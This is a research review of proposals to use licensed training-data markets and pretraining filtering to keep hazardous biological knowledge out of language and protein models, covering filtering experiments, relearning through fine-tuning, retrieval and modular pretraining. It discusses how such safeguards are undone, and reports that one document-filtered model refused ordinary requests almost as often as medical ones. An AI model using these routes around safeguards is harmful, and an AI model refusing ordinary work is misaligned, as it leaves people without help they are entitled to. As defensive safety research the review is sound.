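# Licensed training data markets as a means of keeping dangerous knowledge out of AI models

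## The proposal and the premises it rests on

Licensed training data is material that an AI developer may use under a contract with the rights holder or the rights holder's authorised agent. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect much of their text from the open web, but they increasingly buy or license some of it from publishers, data brokers and online marketplaces. One proposal is to use this trade as a safety measure. Sellers could withhold dangerous documents, or at least record what they supplied to whom. The main worry is hazardous knowledge about biology, meaning information that would materially help someone cause mass harm, for instance by making a biological weapon.

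### How a model takes in data

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with a procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training sets the parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model works through an enormous body of text, repeatedly predicting the next fragment. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is whatever comes next. The model acquires its knowledge of cooking, contract law or virology as a by-product of this prediction. That knowledge is spread across the parameters rather than stored in a separate part that a developer could later remove, which is much of the reason for wanting to act before training.

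Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, and others use it to specialise a model for their own purposes. In retrieval, software gives the model documents to read while it answers, without changing its parameters. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) counts those documents as data, which it defines as any information a model receives in training or in use. A document kept out of training can still reach the model through retrieval when someone asks a question.

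Developers treat most of the contents of a training corpus, which is all the data used to train a model, as a trade secret. Some information appears in system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, lists publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. Anthropic runs its own crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them, and says it does not collect pages behind a password or a login. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers training data sources in one sentence, which describes them only as "diverse datasets". Neither card gives proportions, so a reader cannot tell how much of either corpus the company paid for.

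### From producer to developer

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) describes seven stages that data passes through: production, aggregation, processing, pretraining, fine-tuning, retrieval (if the developer uses it) and evaluation. The producers are journalists, academics, companies, people who post online and anyone else who makes something a model could learn from. Aggregators gather this output in bulk. The best-known is Common Crawl, which copies large parts of the web and publishes the copies. Processors, often within the AI company itself, clean and structure the material. Vendors operate alongside the aggregators and sell data. The paper's examples include content owners such as Getty Images and the magazine TIME, specialist suppliers such as Scale AI and Appen, and platforms such as AWS Data Exchange.

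In the training data trade, a licence is a contract that permits stated uses of material, usually for a fee. A data broker is a firm that gathers data from others and resells it, with or without the rights holders' permission. A data marketplace is a platform on which many sellers offer data to many developers on stated terms. A publisher that licenses its own archive is neither, and it presumably knows its material better than a broker or marketplace would.

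Suppose a virologist writes an article about how a virus infects cells. The journal's publisher may license its whole archive, including the article, to an AI developer. A broker may have bought the same archive and included it in a larger package of scientific text. The virologist may also have posted a free copy on a university page, where a crawler finds it. The developer's software then removes duplicates, and one copy goes into pretraining. Of these sources, only the publisher and the broker are sellers who could have withheld the article.

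### Why biological knowledge is a concern now

In September 2026 two leading developers released models that they treat, as a precaution, as able to help someone make a known biological weapon. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 reaches this threshold, and treats it as though it does. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, which a model would reach if it could stand in for the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. OpenAI places GPT-6 Astra in its High category for biology and chemistry, which covers models that can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats.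 Earlier that year, Anthropic wrote that its previous model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if they had it without safeguards.

Some of the evidence comes from a test on troubleshooting virology experiments. Human virologists averaged about 22%, while Mythos 5.1 scored 58% and Astra 56%. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development, and had tightened the limits on dual-use biology, research that serves both beneficial and harmful purposes.

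Anthropic's listed protections for such models include classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, controls on who may have an exemption, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the parameters. All of these deal with a model that has already learned the material, and most work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, modify them, and run the model without the classifiers. This is why there is interest in what goes into the model during training.

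Examination scores measure a model's knowledge, not what a beginner can do with its help in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the latter directly. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model the building of a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Participants received objectives but no protocols, and had to pick the right reagents from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

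Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was significant, although the AI group did better at cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%). In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI slightly lowering the success rate or doubling it. The AI group tended to get further before stopping, with a larger share getting through at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

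We can infer little from this result about the models of late 2026, mostly because of the trial's design. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Many participants struggled with the DNA assembly task because the models gave them the wrong sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems specialised in biology make fewer such mistakes. They also warn against reading their result as a worst-case estimate. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls the result a mid-2025 snapshot and notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The writer adds that the trial covered only novices, and that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect. Expert teams that use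 a model to design something new are a separate threat that is harder to study.

Two things do carry over from the trial, a baseline and a gap between examination results and laboratory results. The baseline is what untrained people manage unaided, which would make a larger effect in a later trial easier to interpret. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit. The gap probably narrows as models improve, but it was wide in 2025, and OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies could change its classification of Astra. The gap also matters to a proposal about data, because withholding text can remove only what text conveys. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most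 helpful resource.

### Governing AI through data

For most of their history, rules about data have protected the people whom the data describes or the people who made it, through privacy and copyright law. In December 2024, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur asked how control over data could instead limit what a model is able to do. They use the term "frontier data governance" for policies that monitor and control data at every stage of development. The case for it starts from weaknesses in the two usual approaches. Limits on computing power restrict how much training a developer can do but not what the model learns, and tests of finished models come after the learning has happened. A rule about data could act on the harmful content itself, at several points along the supply chain.

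Gupta and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier, starting from an objection to regulating models by size. They argue that laws covering only models above some amount of training computation miss small models trained on the right data. Their example is a task in which a model marks out objects in an image. A model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a standard benchmark, while a general model with 3 billion scored 73.4. The comparison shows that size is a poor guide to skill on a narrow task, but it doesn't show that the data made the difference, and the task is unrelated to biology.

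Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge five properties that make data hard to control. Data is non-rival, meaning that one developer's use of a text doesn't leave less of it for others. It is often non-excludable, because little can keep a determined reader away from a text once it is online. It is replicable without loss and at almost no cost, so one leaked dataset can become many. It is vulnerable to attack, because someone can plant harmful material on pages that crawlers are likely to visit, and outsiders can sometimes extract training data from a finished model. Finally, it is easy to conceal, a property they call obfuscatability. A developer can encrypt data, disguise it or move it through covert channels, and an on-site inspector would see nothing unusual.

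Computing hardware is much easier to control than data. A chip can be in only one data centre at a time, the supply chain is highly concentrated, and chips are easy to count and housed in large buildings. Governments have been able to put export controls on chips for these reasons, whereas a dataset fits on a hard drive. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast has limits. Nobody can yet reliably monitor what chips are doing once they are installed, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given result.

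Licensed sale is attractive because it gives some data a few of the traits of hardware. A sale has a named seller, a named buyer, a contract and usually an invoice, and material behind a paywall is at least partly excludable. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest several measures for this part of the chain, including customer identity checks, hidden markers (canary tokens) that reveal unauthorised use, and duties to report datasets to a government auditor. They also point out that a developer could avoid all of these measures by generating synthetic data in private, without buying anything.

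### The argument in five premises

Hausenloy and colleagues propose measures across the whole supply chain. The case for licensed markets as a safeguard relies mostly on the sellers, and it holds only if all of the following are true.

1. A model trained without certain material lacks the matching capability, and the lack lasts.
2. The sellers of training data are few enough to supervise.
3. Enough of the hazardous material reaches developers through those sellers.
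4. The sellers can recognise the hazardous material and withhold it.
5. Outsiders can check what a developer used.

From these follows the strong conclusion: licensed data markets can prevent AI models from acquiring hazardous capability.

The first premise is that data filtering, the removal of chosen material from a corpus before training, leaves a real gap in what the model can do. It also requires the gap to remain when someone fine-tunes the model or gives it the missing documents through retrieval. Researchers use the term tamper resistance for how much further training it takes to restore a removed capability. The second premise concerns market structure, and it would fail if a developer refused by one seller could easily find another. The third depends on coverage, the share of the hazardous material in a corpus that came from licensed sales. The fourth depends on recall, the share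 of hazardous items that a seller's screening catches, and on precision, the share of flagged items that are in fact hazardous. A seller with poor precision would withhold a good deal of harmless medical material. The fifth depends on provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and who has handled it.

The middle premises multiply. Write *c* for coverage, *s* for the share of those licensed sales that supervised sellers handle, and *r* for the recall of their screening. The share of hazardous material that the whole arrangement keeps out of a corpus is then at most

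*c* × *s* × *r*.

If, to use invented figures that are generous to the proposal, half of the hazardous material arrived under licence, supervised sellers handled 80% of those sales, and their screening caught 90% of what it should, the arrangement would keep out at most 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%, of the material. At least 64% would go into training as before. The share kept out could be lower than 36% because data can be copied, and an article that a publisher withholds is still in the corpus if a crawler found a free copy. The calculation also doesn't show whether losing 36% of the relevant text would weaken a model by a third or hardly at all, which is a question for the first premise.

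One can also draw a weak conclusion, that licensed markets can help document what developers trained their models on. This does not depend on whether filtering works or whether a seller can tell a dangerous protocol from a harmless one, so it does not require the first and fourth premises. The third can be weakened to the claim that a worthwhile part of the corpus, hazardous or not, passes through sellers who keep records. The second and fifth are still needed in some form, since someone has to collect the records and compare them with what the developer declares. A person can therefore consistently reject the strong conclusion and accept the weak one. After an incident, such records could show an investigator that a developer had bought a particular archive, but they would not by themselves establish that the developer had trained on it, or that it had trained on nothing else.

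## What filtering the training text does to a language model

Researchers can test the first premise by training two models from scratch, one on a full corpus and one on a filtered copy, and comparing what the models can do. In these experiments the researchers removed the text themselves, mostly from corpora copied from the open web, and no seller took part. This doesn't affect the test of the premise, because removing a document has the same effect on the model whoever removes it. But researchers can search the whole corpus, while a seller can withhold only what it sells, so the results are probably close to the best that sellers could achieve.

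### Taking biology out of the corpus

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of the biological case. They targeted proxy knowledge rather than real weapons knowledge. Proxy knowledge here means facts about dual-use biology that are fairly harmless in themselves but closely related to dangerous ones.

The filter has two stages. To prepare the first, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the proxy topics. Software then searched every document in the corpus for those terms, which takes very little computing, and kept any document with fewer than two of them. About 91.6% of pretraining documents passed this stage. The rest could go on to a small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples to tell proxy material from ordinary biology and from general text. The whole pipeline took less than 1% of the computing used to train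 the model.

The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, which are fragments of text, usually short words or parts of longer ones. Most of the corpus was general web text, but the last 50 billion tokens contained more instructional and specialist material. The strong filter deleted every document the keyword list flagged, without using the classifier, and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the late-stage ones. The weak filter did the same to the pretraining documents but passed flagged late-stage documents to the classifier, which cleared almost half of them and reduced late-stage removals to 4.96%. A seller that relied on keywords alone might discard harmless science at a similar rate.

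The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions on the proxy topics. The options in such questions can give away the answer, and always picking the longest one scores 46%, when guessing should give 25%. The researchers therefore dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a fill-in test of 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options together and software measures the probability it assigns to each answer separately. The filtered models scored at about chance level on the fill-in test. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice test, although a competing safeguard, applied after training, produced even lower scores there. The filtered models showed no apparent loss in general knowledge, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension.

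A crude filter can therefore leave a real gap in the knowledge of a model this size. It is less clear how much that gap reduces the model's usefulness for making weapons. The questions test recall of facts, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found that high scores on written tests did not carry over to laboratory work. The models were also weak by the standards of their time. O'Brien and colleagues stopped once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio questions, and they never turned any of the models into chatbots.

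One of their failed experiments adds to the doubt about the questions. They trained models on deliberately false biology, expecting scores to fall further, but the filtered models' scores often rose. False text shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect it made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

### Anthropic's smaller effect

Anthropic published its own experiment in August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier gave every document a harmfulness score, the researchers removed those above a threshold, and they trained a model on what was left. Its accuracy on WMDP questions was 30.8%, against 33.7% for an unfiltered twin. They call this a 33% reduction, which is correct if one counts only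 the part of each score that exceeds guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

An otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text scored 8.7 percentage points above chance. The filtered model scored 2.9 points lower, losing about a third of that margin. Each score has an uncertainty of 0.4 points, so the loss is roughly 28% to 39% of the margin if the two errors are independent. The effect looks real, but the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to lose. Tests of prose, code, general knowledge and natural science showed no significant drop. Mathematics scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

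It is hard to say why O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model scored near chance while Anthropic's kept two-thirds of its margin above chance, partly because Anthropic describes its model only as medium-sized. A likely reason is that O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much text, whereas Anthropic reported the result for a filtering threshold that did not reduce useful abilities.

More surprisingly, a small classifier worked better on its own than when combined with a large model that had scored higher in testing. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had language models write harmful and harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model working from written rules about what counts as harmful, did best on this synthetic test. It scored 0.96 on the F1 measure, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A far smaller model,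 fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Running the large model over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers added it to the small one as an extra step. The model trained on the output of this two-step filter scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the model trained on unfiltered text.

Chen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The synthetic documents were answers to exam questions, and real pretraining documents may look quite different. The definition of harm may also be too subtle for written instructions, so a classifier learns it better from examples. Either way, a publisher that bought a screening tool for its test score could not be sure the tool would protect anything.

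### Filtering fragments instead of documents

Removing whole documents is a coarse way to filter training text. A news story about indoor farming may contain only one sentence on pathogens, yet a model can learn a surprising amount from small scraps of text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from English web pages that quoted a few French phrases. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore compares filtering individual tokens with filtering whole documents.

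The researchers could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the knowledge to remove and biology as the related knowledge to keep. A small classifier marked each token as medical or not. In one variant, the model still read the marked tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaced them.

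Token filtering damaged biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. Rathi and Radford measure the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, which is the computing used to train the filtered model divided by the computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error in predicting medical text. For the largest models, replacing medical tokens with placeholders gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, while removing whole documents gave one of about 30-fold. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew.

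Prediction error falls only slowly as computing grows, so a 7,000-fold slowdown does not mean 7,000 times less medical knowledge. Other tests still support the general finding. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two sets of medical examination questions. When the token-filtered models gave free-form answers to health questions, a judging model rated those answers at most a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. The token-filtered models' scores in other subjects did not fall, except slightly in biology.

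A seller of licensed text normally delivers or withholds whole articles, so the relevant figure for licensing is 30 rather than 7,000, unless the seller also cuts passages out of the articles it delivers. When the researchers later trained the models to decline medical questions, the document-filtered model also refused ordinary requests, almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered models learned to distinguish the two about as well as the unfiltered model, or better.

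### How long the gap lasts

Removing knowledge from an open-weight model is useful only if that knowledge is hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for up to 10,000 further steps on about 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, and the models still showed substantial resistance. This was more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Further training on unrelated text quickly undid those safeguards but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

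They accept that this is a small amount of training, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect good data to be scarcer than the means to train. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would probably take rarer expertise. If they are right, the proposal has a benefit beyond pretraining, because sellers who refuse to supply such collections could also hinder someone trying to restore the knowledge that filtering removed.

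Other measurements are less encouraging. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents out of the training corpus of a model with about 1 billion parameters. The filtered model then needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Predicting papers is a less demanding test than answering questions. The unfiltered model had trained on web pages, so some of the filtered model's gain probably came from learning the style of journal articles rather than medical knowledge.

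Glarou and Jaggi also tried a stronger defence, in which they trained the model at intervals during pretraining to do badly on some of the documents the filter had removed. The number of tokens needed for recovery rose about twentyfold, to about 2.09 million, with little harm to general ability. But a developer needs the removed documents to do this, so it could not use the defence if the seller withheld them.

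In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) followed recovery over much longer stretches of training. They cut documents about Rust, a programming language, to 3% of their usual share in the training corpus of a 7-billion-parameter model. The filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. Once they restored the full corpus, the filtered model closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. After extra training equal to 13% of the original run, 37% of its short Rust programs compiled, up from 18%, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model.

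Models also needed less data to learn the withheld material as they improved at everything else. The researchers withheld the capitals of countries from another 7-billion-parameter model and restored them at different points in its training. At the last three points, in order, the model needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens that learning from scratch would have taken. To check whether such models had just become faster learners, the researchers taught chess models an invented rule as hard as the real one withheld from them. The invented rule took between 2.4 and 16 times as much data as the real one. The models had evidently already learned part of the missing skill, and their test scores did not reliably show how much.

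These findings do not contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues, who tested relearning with only 305 million tokens, or 0.055% of the original training. Marosi and Antal continued training much further. Filtering also still works better than removing knowledge afterwards. Chess models that had never learned a skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as models that had learned it and then lost it. The premise requires filtering to leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge, but the experiments support only a gap that withstands modest efforts to fill it and becomes easier to fill as models improve.

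### Supplying the text later

A filtered model can use the missing information without being retrained if someone gives it the relevant document. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, each designed to be hard for a non-expert alone but trivial for a non-expert with the abstract. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract, so filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to read and use them.

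This is a serious limit now that models routinely search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, because a person could have searched for the same document without it. That seems right for a single fact in a single abstract, but the argument is weaker for a task that requires finding, understanding and combining many papers, which is the kind of help a novice would want. A safeguard added after training made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts, but none of the defences held against further training combined with supplied documents.

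A developer that keeps its model on its own computers could use the same result by training on filtered text and connecting a database of sensitive papers only for users it has checked. Publishers would then license those papers for reading instead of for training.

### Removing only part of the material

Sellers would remove only part of the hazardous text, at most 36% under the generous hypothetical figures used earlier. Marosi and Antal's work can be used to estimate the effect of such a partial removal, and is also relevant to the suspicion that a strong model will infer whatever is missing.

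Researchers trained chess models on games without checks, then showed them positions with the king in check. In 65–68% of games, the legal reply the models ranked highest was the move actually played, close to the 68–71% for fully trained models. The models had learned a good deal about sensible replies from the rest of chess. The rule that a player must get out of check transferred less well. A related model, trained on games with checks but never on the replies, put about half of its probability on moves that ignore the check. In a notation for molecules, a model without the relevant training gave the correct symbol a probability of 0.0004, so it had inferred almost nothing in that case.

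A formula summarises the pattern. Let *f* be the share of a skill's own training material that stays in, and let τ stand for what the rest of the corpus teaches about the skill, measured against what its own material would add. Partial removal multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

(*f* + τ) / (1 + τ).

In chess, τ fell from about 0.15 in weaker models to about 0.014 in stronger ones. The stronger models therefore depended more on the material, which would explain why Rathi and Radford found that filtering works better at larger scale. The table applies the formula to a question that an unfiltered model would get right 80% of the time.

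| Share of the material removed | Weaker model (τ = 0.15) | Stronger model (τ = 0.014) |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 73% | 72% |
| 90% | 47% | 31% |
| 97% | 39% | 15% |
| 100% | 34% | 5% |

Removing 36% of the text lowers either model's score by seven or eight percentage points. For the stronger model, much of the effect appears only when the last tenth of the material is removed. The formula predicted results well for chess and capital cities but less accurately for other subjects. Nobody has tested it on biology, so the exact percentages mean little there.

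Other work supports the shape of the curve, however. Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their classifier's labels and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to the licensing case. The researchers tried to remove virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and in one experiment they left half of the training data unlabelled so that the filter could not catch it. The filtered model did as well on those subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. A developer's own filter could catch much of what sellers let through, but then the sellers would contribute only by removing text that the developer's filter would have missed.

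### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Roland and colleagues mainly tested an alternative to deleting training text. Their method adds several small modules to a model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always updates, while the shared part of the model updates only some of the time. Most virology-specific knowledge therefore ends up in that module. The developer can switch the module off for the general public and leave it on for a vaccine laboratory, or delete it before releasing the model's parameters.

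With a module switched off, the model behaved much like one trained on filtered data, and it resisted a small amount of further training about as well. One training run produced all the versions, whereas filtering needed a separate run for each of the five combinations of subjects the researchers compared. The similarity to filtering held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. With half the labels missing, the modular model excluded the unwanted subjects clearly better than the filtered one. Its performance on those subjects matched that of an unfiltered model given 60% of the training, compared with 85% for the filtered model. This may be because what the model learns from unlabelled virology text also tends to collect in the virology module once that module has specialised.

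A developer using modules needs accurate labels on the data it buys, which a publisher could supply without withholding anything. However, the developer ends up holding the complete model, including the dangerous parts, and has to keep it from being stolen. Roland and colleagues have not tested the method at the scale of leading models, or after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They warn that no method may be able to separate subjects that overlap heavily, as vaccine research and weapons research do.

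### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering has so far worked well only for removing knowledge. It has been less successful at removing behaviour, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien's team suspects that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents but can pick up a general tendency from almost anything in the corpus.

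Rosser and Lee, working in a training programme for AI safety research, found the same difficulty in fine-tuning data. They looked for the examples most responsible for traits such as telling users that their feelings are valid, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. For most traits, this had no more effect than removing examples at random. The model still used bold type even after they deleted every bold marker from the data. Filtering did affect whether the model refused harmful requests. They guess that the model had already acquired most of these habits in earlier training, and that fine-tuning only brought them out.

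The breadth of the filtering also seems to matter. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that filtering builds durable safeguards when it covers whole domains of science or engineering, but not when it covers simple tendencies or niche topics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a similar view, though it draws on some of the same experiments and so is not fully independent support. The evidence therefore favours withholding a broad area of biology, which is awkward for a seller because most of that area has legitimate readers. Withholding only a handful of the most alarming papers would be cheaper and easier to defend.

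### What developers have said about their own filters

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety but disclose little about it. OpenAI, which is among the more specific, says in its documentation for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, that it filtered the pretraining text for hazardous biosecurity knowledge with the filters it had built for GPT-4o (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Casper and colleagues cite Wallace and colleagues, who found this filtering ineffective.

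Nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell why. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that no developer had given precise details of what it filtered, how, how much, or how it judged success. A year later, Casper and colleagues found that model documentation still often omits how much data was removed. Some filters do not yet address dangerous knowledge specifically. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists the removal of duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the pretraining corpus, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

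## What filtering does to models trained on biological sequences

Biological sequence models are trained on proteins or genomes instead of ordinary text. They are easier to filter than chatbots in one respect: public databases label most sequences with their source organism, so a filter can use the label instead of judging what a document means. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) note in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that developers typically release these models with open weights, and that their small size makes them easy to train, share and modify. This makes the choice of training data important.

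### What the models learn

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write each of the 20 standard kinds as a letter. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters. In the ESM-2 family, the training software selects 15% of the letters and hides most of them, and the model assigns a probability to every possible letter at each selected position. Genome models such as Evo 2 read DNA, which has four letters, and predict each letter from those before it.

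Nobody tells the model what any protein does. But natural selection has weeded out most sequences that don't work, so the surviving letters carry information about which changes a protein can tolerate. To judge a mutation, a researcher hides the position and compares two of the model's probabilities:

score = log *p*(new letter) − log *p*(original letter).

A strongly negative score suggests that the mutation does damage. BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted an earlier ESM model to the spike protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. According to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*, which introduces the company's own protein model, the adapted model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Knowing which mutations a virus can tolerate helps people who track and treat disease, but could also help someone trying to make a virus more dangerous.

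### What ESM3-open and Evo 2 leave out

Two developers responded to this risk by leaving out some of the viral data. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* describes ESM3-open, the 1.4-billion-parameter open-weight version of ESM3. The company removed virus-related data and some proteins from select agents, which are pathogens and toxins under special US controls.

The genome model Evo 2 has up to 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) reports that the training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants) but included those of viruses that infect bacteria. The team was releasing the parameters, code and training data, and did not want to spread the ability to manipulate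 or design human viruses. The worry has some basis, since Ars Technica's *Large genome models used to design new viruses* (2026) reports that such models have already produced new viruses of some kind.

The exclusion seemed to work. Evo 2 predicted the genomes of the excluded viruses poorly, and its scores did not correlate with laboratory measurements of human viral proteins. When the team tried to generate such proteins with it, the output was effectively random. Brixi and colleagues warned that later training for a specific task might get around the exclusion. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that Evo 2 could regain some of the missing ability with few resources, although its predictions remained too unreliable to be easily misused.

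The effect of the exclusion is hard to judge because nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. ESM3-open did have an unfiltered counterpart. Maiwald and colleagues report that filtering substantially weakened ESM3-open's predictions about mutations in viral proteins and had little effect on its other predictions, but that nobody had measured how hard the filtering was to undo.

A model trained without viruses can still represent viral proteins differently from cellular ones. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) found that a simple boundary separates the two groups in the lists of numbers that ESM3-open uses internally to represent proteins. The separation may only reflect how viral proteins differ from the cellular ones in the training data, so it need not mean that the model has learned about viruses. The paper suggests that the signal could help software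 screen for viral sequences.

### Training with and without viral proteins

To measure the effect of filtering directly, Maiwald and colleagues trained 23 models with the ESM-2 design, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on the full corpus of about 49.5 million protein sequences and each of the others on one of four filtered versions. Each broader filter removed everything the narrower ones did and more.

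| Removed from the corpus | Sequences removed | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins and close relatives from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

The widest filter covers non-viral relatives because a model might learn about a viral protein from a similar one in a cell. The only 3-billion-parameter models the researchers trained were an unfiltered one and the two with the widest filters.

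The first of three tests was the training task on proteins the models had not seen. The score is the loss, measured in nats, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct letter. If the loss rises by *x* nats, the model's typical probability for the correct letter is multiplied by e^−*x*. Guessing evenly among 20 letters would give a loss of about 3 nats.

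The second test was predicting the effects of mutations. Scientists make many mutants of a protein in the laboratory and measure how well each one works. The researchers compared the model's ranking of the mutants with the laboratory ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The test used 31 such datasets for viral proteins and 186 for other proteins. The table gives the effect of removing all viral proteins.

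| Parameters | Rise in loss on viral proteins (nats) | Change in rank correlation on viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

The largest model's typical probability for the correct viral letter was 16% lower (e^−0.173 ≈ 0.84). On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by at most 0.008 nats at any model size, which changes the typical probability for the correct letter by less than 1%. The changes in rank correlation are statistically significant only for the two largest model sizes.

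In the third test, the models predicted which amino acids that are far apart in the chain touch once the protein has folded. The largest filtered model's precision fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and rose by 0.6 points on others.

The effect of filtering grew with model size because larger unfiltered models learned more about viruses. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the unfiltered model's rank correlation on viral mutations by 0.196, but the filtered model's by only 0.071. On non-viral mutations, both improved by about 0.23. Rathi and Radford had found the same pattern when they filtered medical text.

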